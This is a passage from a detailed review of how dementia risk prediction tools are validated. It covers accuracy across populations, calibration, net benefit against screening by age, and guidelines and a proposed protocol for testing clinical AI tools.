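More than half of the models have had only partial validation, in which the new dataset lacks one or more of the tool's variables. The researchers then drop the missing item or replace it with something similar, so they are no longer testing the original tool. If the missing item was important, such as a memory complaint, the AUC will probably be too low. But it can also be too high, for example if a detailed memory test replaces a single question. Stephan and colleagues therefore left partial validations out of their averages, so the Alzheimer's risk index from the Australian National University (ANU-ADRI) has no pooled figure, even though researchers have tested it many times.

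Large datasets don't solve this problem. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* describes a machine-learning score from UK Biobank and tests a reduced version in All of Us, a US research programme. The researchers matched 23 of the score's risk factors, dropped five because the numbers were too small, and refitted the reduced model in UK Biobank. They then tested it on 281,033 white, 86,927 Black and 19,498 Asian participants in All of Us. In all three groups, people with high scores had substantially more dementia than people with low scores, which is encouraging. However, All of Us had no dates for the onset of dementia, so the test could not show whether the model predicts dementia within a given number of years. The test also provides no direct evidence about the full score.

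### The Cambridge model in memory clinics

Tools that predict who will progress from MCI to dementia are mostly built on data from research volunteers, so testing them on clinic patients is valuable. Lee, Vaghari and colleagues (2024), a team led from the University of Cambridge, attempted such a test in *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*. Their model combines scores from a memory test and the MMSE with an MRI measure of grey matter density in the part of the brain most involved in memory.

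Lee and colleagues trained the model on 410 people with MCI from ADNI, of whom 120 developed Alzheimer's disease within three years and 290 did not. It classified 82% of them correctly, with a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 81% and an AUC of 0.84. These headline figures come from the ADNI volunteers, not from clinic patients, and were obtained by cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on nine-tenths of the group and testing it on the rest. Like many ADNI models, it also has incorporation bias, because the MMSE is one of its three inputs.

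The MRI scan added very little. The AUC was 0.83 without it, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. This may be the paper's most useful finding for a health service that scans few of its patients.

Lee and colleagues then applied the trained model to three new groups. The first was 609 other ADNI participants. The model's score was highest in people with Alzheimer's disease, lower in those with MCI and lowest in healthy people. That is a fairly easy test, since doctors can already tell most of these people apart. Among the 106 people with MCI, for whom a forecast would be most useful, the score correlated only weakly with how fast they later declined (0.25, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one).

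The second group was 272 patients from memory clinics in the UK. They had no follow-up data yet, so the model's forecasts for them couldn't be checked. The third was 605 people from a memory clinic study in Singapore, with up to six years of follow-up. In this group, the model's score had a hazard ratio of 2.84 for developing Alzheimer's disease, after adjusting for the clinic's diagnosis at the first visit. A hazard ratio above 1 means that people with higher scores developed the disease at a faster rate. This is evidence that the score adds information to the doctors' first diagnosis, and few MCI models have comparable evidence. But a hazard ratio doesn't show how many patients the model would misclassify.

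More varied clinic data are becoming available. *Neuroimaging‐based artificial intelligence for predicting dementia progression* (Martin, Biondo and colleagues, 2025) linked MRI scans to the health records of 1,140 people at an NHS trust in south London to test scan-based prediction. About 58% of them were white and 20% were Black, a much more varied group than ADNI's volunteers.

### Ethnic group and sex

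A tool that performs well on average can still perform poorly in one group. *External Validation of Dementia Prediction Models* (Dhana, Beck and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools on 1,159 Black and 971 white older people in Chicago. Over 18 years, 23.7% of the Black participants and 17.2% of the white participants developed dementia.

| Tool | AUC, Black participants | AUC, white participants |
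|---|---|---|
| BDSI | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) | 0.77 (0.70–0.85) |
| ANU-ADRI | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) | 0.75 (0.70–0.81) |
| Dementia Risk Score, ages 65–79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Dementia Risk Score, ages 80–95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CAIDE | 0.55 (0.51–0.58) | 0.53 (0.48–0.57) |

None of the tools ranked Black participants less accurately than white ones, but the Dementia Risk Score and CAIDE underestimated risk about tenfold, so a person with a 20% chance of dementia might be told 2%. Dhana and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop separate models for each race. Their results give only limited support for this, because the underestimate was about as large in white participants. A more likely cause is that the Chicago study differed from the studies used to develop the tools in age, follow-up or diagnosis. For example, the Dementia Risk Score was developed using diagnoses in British doctors' records,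 which miss many cases, while the Chicago study used formal diagnostic criteria. Adjusting the predictions to local dementia rates would probably help both groups.

A tool could also have similar AUCs in two groups but miss more cases in one of them when a clinic flags everyone above a fixed score.

Differences by sex look small. Huque and Anstey found that CAIDE had an AUC of 0.68 in men and 0.67 in women in the US cohort, and 0.58 in men and 0.61 in women in UK Biobank. In Whitehall II, the UK Biobank Dementia Risk Score had an AUC of 0.78 in men and 0.69 in women, but with so few cases this gap could easily be due to chance.

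### Poorer countries and people with little schooling

About three-quarters of the tests in the meta-analysis took place in high-income countries and the rest in upper-middle-income countries, with none in low-income countries. Four models were tested at both income levels, and all four had lower AUCs in the upper-middle-income countries. BDSI, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.68, and CAIDE from 0.62 to 0.56. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Stephan and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, but with so few tests a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. The four drops also aren't independent evidence, since most of the results from upper-middle-income countries come from one project, the 10/66 Study.

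There are good reasons to expect the tools to lose some accuracy in new populations. *Dementia risk factors look different around the world, large USC study finds* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that rates of low education, high blood pressure and smoking vary widely between countries. A risk factor does little to distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk where nearly everyone has it. In the Dominican Republic, 71% of 10/66 participants had not completed primary school, so most of them would get points for low education.

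One new score is intended for low- and middle-income countries, where around 60% of the world's dementia cases now occur, according to Northumbria University's *New dementia risk tool designed for the countries that need it most*. Pakpahan and colleagues built it using data on 11,143 people aged 65 or over from the 10/66 Study, of whom 1,069 developed dementia over an average of 3.8 years. They started with 53 possible predictors and kept five: age, social engagement, physical activity, high blood pressure and difficulty handling money. The total score, from 0 to 9, corresponds to a risk of dementia over three years. Adding food insecurity and household assets, which seemed likely to matter in poorer places, didn't improve the predictions.

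Pakpahan and colleagues developed the score in China, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico and Venezuela, and tested it in Mexico and Peru. The AUC was 0.75 (0.72–0.79) across the two test countries, 0.70 in Mexico and 0.82 in Peru, and the predicted risks were close to the observed risks. All seven countries used the same interviews and diagnostic method, so this was an easier test than use in an ordinary clinic would be. The five factors' associations with dementia also differed between countries. Difficulty handling money was associated with about four times the risk of dementia in China but made almost no difference in Peru, where people with high blood pressure had a lower risk.

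The bigger problem is that age alone had an AUC of 0.73 in the two test countries. In Mexico, China and the Dominican Republic, the score's small advantage over age could have been due to chance. Pakpahan and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the cases found against the false alarms. By that measure, the score clearly beat age only in Cuba. They conclude that it doesn't add enough to justify population screening or clinical decisions in most of these settings, where age would probably work as well and be far more practical. They see more use for it in research, such as choosing people for trials.

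Education is the least studied of these differences. Neither the Chicago comparison nor Huque and Anstey's broke accuracy down by schooling, although people who never went to school may do badly on a memory test for reasons unrelated to dementia. In the 10/66 results, the five-factor score had its lowest AUCs in Mexico and the Dominican Republic, the two countries with the largest shares of participants who had not finished primary school (about 70%), and its highest in Peru, where the share was under 20%. The AUCs for age alone followed much the same pattern, so the cause may be the difficulty of diagnosing dementia in people with little schooling rather than the score itself. Because the seven countries differ in many other ways, researchers would need to compare people with and without schooling within the same country to identify the cause.

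## What does a tool's accuracy mean for the patients it flags?

An AUC measures how well a tool ranks people. A clinic using the tool has to pick a cut-off and call in everyone who scores above it, so it needs to know how many of those people will turn out to have dementia. That number depends on the patients as well as the tool.

### One thousand patients

The Passive Digital Marker searches health records for undiagnosed dementia and gives each patient a probability. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% at a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose a clinic runs the tool on 1,000 older patients, 60 of whom (6%) have undiagnosed dementia. The 6% is illustrative: Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues (2022), in *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, expected that share of patients to receive a new diagnosis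 in a year of usual care, but the share with undiagnosed dementia could well be different.

| | Dementia | No dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 188 | 234 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 752 | 766 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 46 of the 60 cases. But it also flags 188 of the 940 people without dementia, or 20% of a much larger group. The positive predictive value is 46 out of 234, or about 20%, so about four in five of the patients called in would not have dementia.

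When the same tool is run unchanged on 1,000 people from a matched study, half of whom have dementia, it flags 380 of the 500 people with dementia and 100 of the 500 without it. Its positive predictive value is then about 79%.

Boustani and colleagues also quote an overall accuracy of 85% at this cut-off, which can't be right. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of ill and healthy people, so here it must lie between 76% and 80%. The tool's randomised trial used a higher cut-off. Within a year, doctors diagnosed dementia or MCI in 24.0% of flagged patients who had not completed the trial's questionnaire, compared with 11.3% of unflagged ones.

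The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who don't have the condition. In the example it is 98%, only about four percentage points higher than the 94% of all patients who had no dementia.

This figure also changes from one population to another. *Pairwise External Validation of Plasma Biomarker–Based Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes models that used blood tests, among other data, to predict amyloid in the brain, not dementia. The researchers trained the models on ADNI participants and tested them on people from a prevention trial. The models ranked people only slightly less accurately in the second group, but the negative predictive value fell from 83% to 64%, so more than a third of the people they cleared had amyloid. Amyloid was more common in the second group (62% against 47%), which alone would have lowered the figure to about 73%. Other differences, such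 as how laboratories measured the blood proteins, presumably explain the rest of the fall.

### Good ranking with wrong risks

Many tools report a probability, and patients and doctors will take it at face value. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people given a 10% risk will have or develop dementia.

The 1,000-patient example also shows that the Passive Digital Marker is poorly calibrated. Everyone it flags has a predicted probability of at least 50%, so if the predictions were right, at least half of the flagged patients would have dementia, but only 20% do. Part of the reason is probably that dementia was more common in the data used to build the tool (2,159 people with dementia and 11,558 without), as Schliep and colleagues note. But even if dementia were as common among the patients as it was in that data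 (about 16%), only 42% of those flagged would have it.

A formula makes it easier to see how a model can rank people well and still give them the wrong risks. Frentz and colleagues tested a Dutch model that adds up weighted points for age, stroke, memory complaints and needing help with complex tasks, and then converts the sum, *L*, into a risk:

risk = 1 − exp(−0.0614 × exp(*L*))

For a 71-year-old with none of the three problems, *L* is about zero and the risk is 6.0%. Replacing 0.0614 with a tenth of its value would lower this person's risk to 0.6% and lower everyone else's too. The order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUC.

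Overall calibration compares the average predicted risk with the share of people who develop the condition. In the Dutch test, the average prediction was 6.3%, but only 0.4% of participants reported dementia. The model's true error was almost certainly smaller than this gap, because many participants had been followed for only a few years and people who developed dementia may have stopped answering questionnaires.

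A model can be right on average and still spread the risks too widely or too narrowly. Researchers measure this with the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. *Deriving the anticholinergic medication index for delirium and falls in older people* provides an example from outside dementia, a model that predicts hospital admissions. In new patients, the model's AUC was 0.72 and there were only 7% more admissions than predicted, but the slope was 0.69. The model overestimated risk for the patients it placed above 30%, though they made up only 2% of the total.

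A calibration plot shows where such errors lie. Researchers usually sort people into groups by predicted risk, then plot each group's average prediction against its observed rate. The two match for any group on the diagonal. Separate plots for different kinds of patient can reveal opposite errors that cancel out in a combined plot. *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* (Brain, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that CAIDE's predicted risks looked about right across 13,132 middle-aged people in the east of England as a whole. But CAIDE overestimated risk in women and underestimated it in men at the higher risk levels.

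A health service with good local data can often repair calibration by adjusting the formula's constant, or by stretching or shrinking the spread of risks, but this won't correct a tool that ranks patients in the wrong order. Pakpahan and colleagues suggest recalibrating country by country, as heart specialists already do.

### Weighing cases found against false alarms

Whether 46 cases found are worth 188 false alarms depends on how bad a false alarm is. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

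net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold, meaning the lowest probability of dementia at which an assessment is worth doing. Someone who sets the threshold at 10% accepts nine unnecessary assessments to find one case. Each false positive therefore counts as p/(1 − p) of a true positive, which is one-ninth at a 10% threshold and one-quarter at 20%.

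For the 1,000 patients at 10%, the sum is 46 − 188/9, or about 25, so using the tool is as good as finding 25 cases with no false alarms.

| Threshold | Use the tool | Assess everyone | Assess nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +25 | −44 | 0 |
| 20% | −1 | −175 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 patients.*

The tool is useful only to a clinic whose threshold, the risk of dementia at which it considers an assessment worthwhile, lies between about 2% and just under 20%. Just under 20% of flagged patients have dementia (the positive predictive value), so a clinic with a threshold of 20% would do slightly better to assess nobody than to follow the tool. Roughly 2% of unflagged patients have dementia too, so a clinic with a threshold below that would do better to assess everybody.

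This calculation keeps the published cut-off fixed. In a full decision curve analysis, researchers repeat it over a range of thresholds and move the tool's cut-off to match each one. This works for a clinic only if the predicted risks are well calibrated, since otherwise a cut-off labelled 10% might correspond to an actual risk of 3%.

The threshold is a judgement about what matters to people, so no dataset can supply it. The people with the best claim to set it are the patients who would be assessed, the clinicians who would do the work and whoever pays for it. They can only set it for a particular next step, because a ten-minute memory test justifies a lower threshold than a lumbar puncture does. They should also set it before anyone tests the tool, because the choice can determine whether the tool appears useful. *Why dementia is often not diagnosed by subtype*, from the United Arab Emirates,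 reports on a model that predicts which patients will get a dementia diagnosis that doesn't name the type. At a 40% threshold, the model's net benefit was 162 per 1,000 patients, against 46 for giving everyone a full work-up. At 20%, the figures were 289 and 284, so the model added little.

Researchers often don't deliberately choose how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Many pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which sets that weighting according to how common the disease is in the sample. If 6% of the sample is ill, one missed case counts as much as about 16 false alarms, whereas if half is ill, it counts as much as one.

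### Four risk scores against age

Doing better than assessing everyone or nobody is an easy test for a tool, since a clinic could also choose whom to assess by age alone. *Estimating Dementia Risk Using Multifactorial Prediction Models* (Kivimäki, Livingston and colleagues, 2023) compared four well-known scores with age alone, using data on 465,929 UK Biobank participants aged 38 to 73. Of these, 3,421 (0.7%) were diagnosed with dementia within ten years. One of the scores was a version of CAIDE that includes *APOE*, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

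The middle columns of the table use a cut-off low enough to flag at least half of the people who later developed dementia. The last column uses a much stricter cut-off, which flags no more than 5% of the people who did not.

| Predictor | AUC | Future cases flagged | Others flagged | False alarms per case found | Cases missed at the strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDE | 0.66 | 52% | 32% | 88 | 91% |
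| CAIDE with *APOE* | 0.73 | 52% | 24% | 66 | 84% |
| BDSI | 0.68 | 55% | 34% | 87 | 88% |
| ANU-ADRI | 0.59 | 55% | 43% | 116 | 89% |
| Age alone | 0.79 | 59% | 19% | 43 | 84% |

Flagging everyone aged 65 or over found more future cases than any of the scores and raised fewer false alarms. At these cut-offs, age therefore has a higher net benefit than the scores at every risk threshold.

The ratios of false alarms to cases are high mostly because dementia was rare in this fairly young group. Age alone wrongly flagged 19% of people, about the same as the Passive Digital Marker in the example, where there were only four false alarms per case. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that a standard US equation for heart disease produces ten or fewer false alarms per case, but some of that gap must be due to heart disease being more common at these ages. They also tested CAIDE over 20 years in 4,865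 members of Whitehall II, 4% of whom developed dementia. CAIDE's AUC was no better there, at 0.65, but its ratio fell to 16 false alarms per case, compared with nine for age alone.

The cohort's wide age range, 38 to 73, favours age as a predictor. But among participants aged 64 to 66, who were too close in age for it to help, the four scores had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.60. Only 5.5% of the people invited to join UK Biobank did so, hospital and death records miss some dementia, and the survey questions didn't exactly match those in BDSI and ANU-ADRI. These other weaknesses could shift the numbers, but they seem unlikely to close such a wide gap. Kivimäki and colleagues advised against using the scores to assess individuals. They preferred prevention campaigns for everyone above a certain age, while accepting that such campaigns do nothing for people in middle age.

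Two months later, *Development and validation of a dementia risk score* (Anatürk, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UK Biobank Dementia Risk Score, built from the same two cohorts. *Identifying individuals at high risk for dementia in primary care* (Reeves, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) presented DemRisk, a score for British general practice with separate models for people aged 60–79 and 80–89.

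Brain and colleagues then tested 12 models in Norfolk. The UK Biobank score had an AUC of 0.81, even without two of its variables, compared with 0.68 for CAIDE. Two scores designed to predict heart disease and stroke did about as well as the UK Biobank score, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80. Brain and colleagues take this as support for using vascular risk factors to predict dementia. They may be right, but both scores also include age, and the AUC of 0.80 is based on only 28 cases of dementia.

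### What a brain scan adds to a doctor's reading

In a commentary with the same title as the 2023 study, the European Academy of Neurology called for more accurate tools and suggested that brain imaging and AI might provide them. One candidate is brain age, which software estimates from an MRI scan. A brain age higher than the person's actual age may be a sign of disease.

Memory clinics that scan patients already have someone look at the images, so brain age is most usefully compared with that person's reading. *Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* (De Vries, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 799 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic. Of these, 387 had MCI and 412 had subjective cognitive decline, meaning they reported problems but tested normally. A trained rater had scored each scan for shrinkage and damage, and a neuroradiologist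 had confirmed the scores. De Vries and colleagues first predicted dementia from these scores, age, sex and the MMSE, then added brain age.

In patients with MCI, the C-index (a form of AUC for people followed for different lengths of time) was 0.63 with or without brain age. In those with subjective decline, adding brain age raised it from 0.77 to 0.79. Adding amyloid status raised it more, to 0.69 in MCI and 0.84 in subjective decline, and brain age then didn't improve the ranking of patients by risk in either group. Across all the patients, each extra year of brain age was associated with a 4% higher rate of dementia after adjustment for the ratings. This association was statistically significant, but a predictor can have a significant association with dementia and still barely change how patients are ranked.

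The result for MCI isn't completely settled. A second program, cNeuro, gave a brain age that was still associated with dementia in these patients after the same adjustment, though one of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the program. The visual ratings also capture less than a radiologist's full report would, so the gain over a full report could be even smaller.

De Vries and colleagues suggest that brain age could help reassure people with subjective decline. Among those below the chosen cut-off, 99% were free of dementia at two years and 91% at ten. But only 39 of the 412 patients developed dementia during follow-up, so reassuring every patient would usually have been right. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same patients. The clinic's eight scanners gave systematically different brain ages, so one cut-off may not suit every hospital.

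The MCI figures show how much predictive values depend on the length of follow-up. At two years, 20% of the patients above the cut-off had dementia. At ten years, 91% did, but so did 72% of those below the cut-off.

### Machine learning against regression

Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives each predictor a fixed weight and adds up the weighted values. Random forests and XGBoost, two popular machine-learning methods, combine many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. *Machine learning models for dementia risk prediction* compares these methods on data from the Sydney Memory and Ageing Study, using 119 people who developed dementia within ten years and 313 who did not. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.71, the random forest 0.66 and XGBoost 0.59. LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, had the highest AUC at 0.75. It kept age, a cognitive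 score, blood glucose and a heart-risk score.

The researchers tested the models on only about 130 people, so luck may explain some of the differences. Methods that look for complicated patterns also need many cases to learn from, and here they had fewer than a hundred. In the amyloid study of 885 people, the random forest did have a real but small advantage, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.90 for logistic regression. That advantage would matter much less to a clinic than the fall in negative predictive value when the models were tested on new people. Vermeulen and colleagues found no advantage for machine learning across their 62 studies of MCI.

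The case for machine learning is stronger when the data don't fit into columns. Schliep and colleagues report that the Passive Digital Marker's one-year predictions scored 0.65 using diagnosis codes alone, 0.70 using prescriptions alone, 0.74 using doctors' written notes alone, and 0.77 using all three. Much of that improvement came from information that simple scores don't use, so a fair comparison would be with a regression that also had access to the notes.

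## What would an agreed validation protocol contain?

The studies described so far each set their own rules for whom to test, how to diagnose dementia and where to put the cut-off, so their results are hard to compare. A validation protocol is a written plan that fixes those choices before anyone sees a result. Dementia risk tools have no agreed protocol. General guidelines for medical AI cover parts of what one would contain, and in October 2026 a group of researchers published an expert consensus on brain-imaging tools for memory clinics.

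### What the general guidelines do

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. It belongs to a family of similarly named guidelines, most of which apply to one stage of a tool's development.

| Guideline | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building a prediction model or testing its accuracy | Lists what the paper should report |
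| PROBAST+AI | After such a study | Helps readers judge how likely bias is |
| STARD-AI | Testing AI as a diagnostic test | Lists what the paper should report |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use by clinicians | Lists what to report, including safety and how people use the tool |
| SPIRIT-AI | Before a clinical trial | Lists what the trial's protocol should describe |
| CONSORT-AI | After a clinical trial | Lists what the trial's report should describe |
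| FUTURE-AI | Design through to monitoring | Recommends good practice under six principles, such as fairness and robustness |

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes how the organisers developed SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI together, inviting 169 experts to vote on 55 candidate items.

PROBAST+AI updates the checklist that Vermeulen and colleagues used when they rated all 62 MCI studies at high risk of bias. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it. Reviewers rate the two parts separately, so a poorly developed model can still get a good rating for its testing. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis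 in Clinical Care*, the checklist also covers data leakage and whether the predictors would be available when a clinic runs the tool.

A reporting checklist is much weaker than a protocol. A team could match 500 people with dementia to 500 without, take the diagnoses from insurance codes, pick whichever cut-off gives the best result, and report all of this faithfully. The paper could satisfy TRIPOD+AI, but its accuracy figures would still be of little use to a clinic. A PROBAST+AI assessment would identify the problem, but only after the team had spent the money. Even under SPIRIT-AI, which applies before a trial starts, researchers are asked to state their choices but are mostly left to decide what those should be.

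Collins and colleagues also write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they prefer the word "evaluation". CAIDE, for example, had an AUC of 0.77 in the Finns it was built on but averaged 0.60 elsewhere. A protocol can establish only how well a tool worked for certain patients, in certain places, over a certain period.

### What Neuro-AIM agreed

The October 2026 consensus, Neuro-AIM, comes from the DEMON Network, a group of researchers who apply data science to dementia. The network's earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence for dementia research methods optimization*, urged researchers to share their code, use several diverse datasets and follow reporting guidelines. Neuro-AIM covers only AI tools that read brain scans in memory clinics. Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026) reports that the Neuro-AIM team found 18 guidelines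 and 12 policy or legal frameworks on medical AI. Only five of these 30 documents covered brain imaging, and none specifically addressed memory clinics.

The team used a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see the group's views between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one senior person to sway the others. The panel had 16 voting members: six clinicians, six academic researchers and four people from industry. Fourteen completed all three rounds. An independent committee of two ran the process, and a patient and public representative helped shape the questions.

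The panel agreed on eight statements, which Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025), in *From research to clinical practice*, the preprint of the study, group under four themes:

- purpose, meaning what the tools are for
- quality, including how developers should test them
- interactions with clinicians and memory clinics
- privacy and ethics

Six statements reached strong consensus, which the team defined as agreement above 70%, and two reached moderate consensus, at 50–69%. These thresholds are low for such a small panel. If 14 people vote, ten in favour make a strong consensus and seven to nine make a moderate one, so a statement could reach moderate consensus without the support of half the panel.

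The panel's membership also matters. The clinicians were specialists in neurology, neuroradiology and old age psychiatry, so family doctors, who refer most of the patients, had no vote. Companies know what is practical to build, but they gain from standards that are easy to meet. Every affiliation listed on the preprint is in Europe or North America. Other dementia panels have had the same problem. *Delphi consensus guidelines for the use of striatal dopaminergic imaging* reports that 84% of its panel came from those two continents, and that members' experience with particular types of scan may have influenced their answers.

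In MDedge's *New consensus on biomarkers for diagnosis of neurocognitive disorders*, the neurologist Bogdan Draganski worried that using a Delphi to break a complex issue down into an algorithm could introduce subjective bias. He was discussing a different dementia consensus, but the worry is reasonable, because a Delphi measures what experts believe, and on a factual question they could all be wrong. However, some choices in a protocol, such as how many false alarms are acceptable, are judgements whatever the method. A panel is a sensible way to make those choices, provided that it includes the people affected by them.

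Eight statements on four themes leave most of the detailed choices open. The protocol below is one way to make those choices. Its example is a tool that searches general practice records for undiagnosed dementia, with notes on where a forecasting tool would need something different.

### Fixing the tool and its purpose

The protocol starts with the intended use, a written statement of who the tool is for, who uses it, and what decision its output should inform. In the example, the tool might be intended for patients aged 65 or over with no dementia diagnosis. A practice nurse might run it once a year and offer a memory assessment to everyone it flags. The statement might also specify that the tool neither diagnoses dementia nor rules it out. The intended use determines most of the other choices in the protocol, such as which patients to recruit and what the tool has to outperform.

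*Acceptable standards for clinic-based digital cognitive assessments* (2025), a set of recommendations from the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, attributes confusion about how clinics should use computerised memory tests to differences in the tests' performance and intended use.

The developers then lock the model by freezing its weights, its software version and the steps that turn raw records into predictors, and they leave a copy with someone outside the team. The data-processing steps are easy to forget. If one practice records missed appointments as cancellations, a locked model that treats missed appointments as a sign of risk will score that practice's patients too low. The test should include that error, because it would also happen in routine use. If the developers fix the problem during the test, they have created a new version, and the old version's results no longer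 count towards its validation.

The protocol should also set the cut-off in advance, based on how many unnecessary assessments are worth accepting to find one case. De Vries and colleagues chose their brain-age cut-off using the same patients they used to report its accuracy, which tends to make a tool look more accurate than it is. Researchers can still report results at other cut-offs if they label them as exploratory.

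Papers seldom state what result would count as failure, so a team can describe almost any result as promising. A protocol could set a pass mark, for example by requiring that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity be above 70% and that net benefit exceed that of inviting patients by age alone.

Age is a simple comparator, but clinics care about others too. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, has worked with WHO on a shared test for dementia AI. ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for neurological disorders* (2023) notes that the usual alternative to an AI model is a doctor, and suggests measuring how well health workers do on the same patients. In the example, before anyone runs the tool, the practice's doctors could record which patients they already suspect of having dementia, since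 a tool that finds only those patients adds little.

### Recruiting the patients

Researchers should invite consecutive patients, meaning everyone who fits the intended-use statement between two dates. In general practice, that includes people who have had a stroke, people with depression, Parkinson's disease or poor hearing, and people with no relative nearby. If the researchers exclude any of these groups, the intended use has to exclude them too.

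Many people will refuse to take part, and those with failing memory may be more likely to refuse. An ethics committee may allow the researchers to run the tool on anonymous records of the people who refused. If 40% of them score above the cut-off, compared with 24% of participants, the study has probably missed many cases.

A tool meant for international use needs testing in several countries with different health systems as well as different accents. Lee and colleagues used memory clinics in the UK and Singapore, but it would be better for every site to use the same protocol from the start. The hardest sites to recruit are likely to be the most informative, particularly those where many patients have had little schooling.

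### Diagnosing everyone in the same way

Every participant then needs a diagnosis made without the tool. A trained assessor examines each participant, tests their memory and thinking, and interviews someone who knows them well. Two clinicians read the file separately and decide whether the participant has dementia, MCI or neither. If they disagree, a panel decides.

The informant is essential because dementia, unlike MCI, involves a loss of independence, which the patient may not report. A patient may say they pay their own bills when a daughter has been paying them for two years. For patients without an informant, the protocol should specify an alternative, such as watching them do a practical task, so that validation studies don't exclude people who live alone.

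Neither the assessor nor the clinicians should know the tool's output. To avoid incorporation bias, they also shouldn't rely on any test that the tool uses as an input, such as the MMSE. ITU adopts a list of 46 data-quality checks, one of which is to record who was blinded and to what.

Small errors in the reference standard can greatly distort a tool's measured accuracy when a disease is uncommon. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have dementia, and a tool has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The panel recognises all 60 cases but also wrongly diagnoses dementia in 5% of the other 940 patients, which is 47 people. The tool flags 48 of the real cases and, if its errors are unrelated to the panel's, about 9 of the 47 mistaken ones. Its measured sensitivity is then 57 out of 107, or 53%, instead of 80%.

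According to ITU, clinicians misdiagnose these diseases 30% of the time. A research panel with access to an informant interview should do considerably better, but researchers ought to measure how much better. They can send a random tenth of the files to a second panel, preferably in another country, and publish how often the two panels agree.

Researchers need memory tests that have been tested in the local population, with norms for people of the same age and education. Translation alone isn't enough, because a task such as spelling a word backwards depends on schooling in any language and makes no sense in some languages. The 46 checks include one on translation and cultural adaptation. Suitable tests matter even more when a tool uses a cognitive score as an input, because an unsuitable test would then distort both the prediction and the diagnosis.

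### Follow-up and death

For undiagnosed dementia, the assessment should take place within weeks of running the tool. If it takes place a year later, researchers can't tell whether the tool missed an existing case or the dementia developed in the meantime.

Follow-up in a validation study must last as long as the tool's forecast. To test a five-year forecast, researchers should examine every participant at set dates up to year five, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. If they wait for patients to come forward, they will find more dementia among people who see doctors often.

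No company will wait 20 years to test a midlife score. A reasonable compromise is to lock the score and test it on data from a group that other researchers recruited decades ago. This has all the weaknesses of a retrospective study, but it tests the score over the full 20 years that the developers claim it can predict. Otherwise, they can test it over a shorter period and limit their claim to that period.

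The protocol should require an analysis that counts death as a separate outcome, because many older people die before the follow-up ends without having developed dementia. Statisticians call death a competing event. If 20 of 100 people in their late eighties develop dementia within five years and 40 die without it, the five-year risk of dementia is 20%. A standard survival analysis treats the 40 who died as if they had dropped out of the study and might still develop dementia. If both events happen at a steady rate, this analysis would put the risk at 26%. A model trained or tested against that figure will overstate patients' risk, and the error grows with age.

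### Missing results and subgroups

Some patients will have no score because a blood test is missing or because they couldn't lie still in a scanner. Leaving them out makes the tool look better. If it flags 80% of the cases it can score but can't score 15% of all cases, it finds only 68% of all cases. The main figure should be the 68%, because that is the share the tool will find in a clinic.

Missing diagnoses are harder to handle, because dropout isn't random. Researchers can estimate them from what they know about each patient, but it's worth repeating the analysis under a pessimistic assumption, for example that patients who left had dementia twice as often as similar patients who stayed. If the tool misses its pass mark under that assumption, the researchers should report it. It also helps to follow the ITU list's rule of recording why each value is missing, since "not collected" and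 "not applicable" can mean different things.

The protocol also specifies the subgroups in advance, covering at least age band, sex, ethnic group, years of schooling, first language and country. For each subgroup, researchers should report sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cut-off, as well as calibration.

### How many people?

The number of people with dementia in the study determines how precisely it can measure sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity (Se) of 80% to within 5 percentage points (d), with 95% confidence, the standard formula is:

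cases needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025 ≈ 246

If 6% of patients have undiagnosed dementia, researchers have to assess about 4,100 people to find 246 cases. If two-thirds of those invited take part, researchers need to invite about 6,150. The sample would also include roughly 3,850 people without dementia, which is enough to estimate specificity to within about 1.3 percentage points.

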